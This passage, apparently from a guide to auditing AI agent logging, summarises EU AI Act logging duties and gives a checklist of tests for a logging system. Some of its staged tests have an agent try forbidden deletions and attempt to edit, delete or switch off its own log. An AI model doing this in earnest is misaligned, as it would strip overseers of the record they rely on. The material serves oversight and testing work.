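- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

A system in use before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

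Whether the Act covers an agent depends on what the agent is for. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk. The operations agent in the running example can delete every customer record, but it probably would not be high-risk unless it served as a safety component in critical infrastructure. These articles will therefore not require logging for many of the agents that an auditor worries about.

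Even for high-risk systems, the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify fields or a format, and it doesn't require raw text, the model's reasoning, sequence numbers or protection against tampering.

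Technical standards may fill in some of this. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them, and that systems that follow them will be presumed to comply. Dividing the logs could still make audits difficult, because providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs they control. If the provider holds the model's messages and the deployer holds the database's log, an auditor needs both, with matching identifiers.

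### A checklist for judging a logging system

An auditor can test most of a logging system in a few days, using a disposable copy of the company's systems and a staged agent.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does every run have a log? | Compare a month of logs with the scheduler's list of runs |
| Does the logging cover scripts? | Have an agent drop a scratch table from inside a script, then look for the deletion |
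| Can the auditor trace an effect to its cause? | Pick 20 changes from the database's log and find the run behind each |
| Does the log show who allowed an action? | Pick ten actions and find the request, the login's rights at the time and any approval |
| Does the log include denials? | Have an agent attempt a forbidden deletion |
| Does the system notice missing entries? | On a copy of a log, delete one entry from the middle and then the last one, and run the checks each time |
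| Can the agent change its own record? | Have an agent try to edit, delete and switch off its log with every login it has |
| Could the company rewrite the log? | Find out who holds the latest hash outside the company, and how often they receive it |
| Do the clocks agree? | Record one event in every system and compare the times |
| Does redaction keep the evidence? | Log in with a fake password, then check that the password is gone and the host name remains |
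| Can the company parse old logs again? | Convert a run from the oldest month in the archive, starting from its raw text |
| Does the company keep logs long enough? | Compare the retention period with how long past incidents took to discover |
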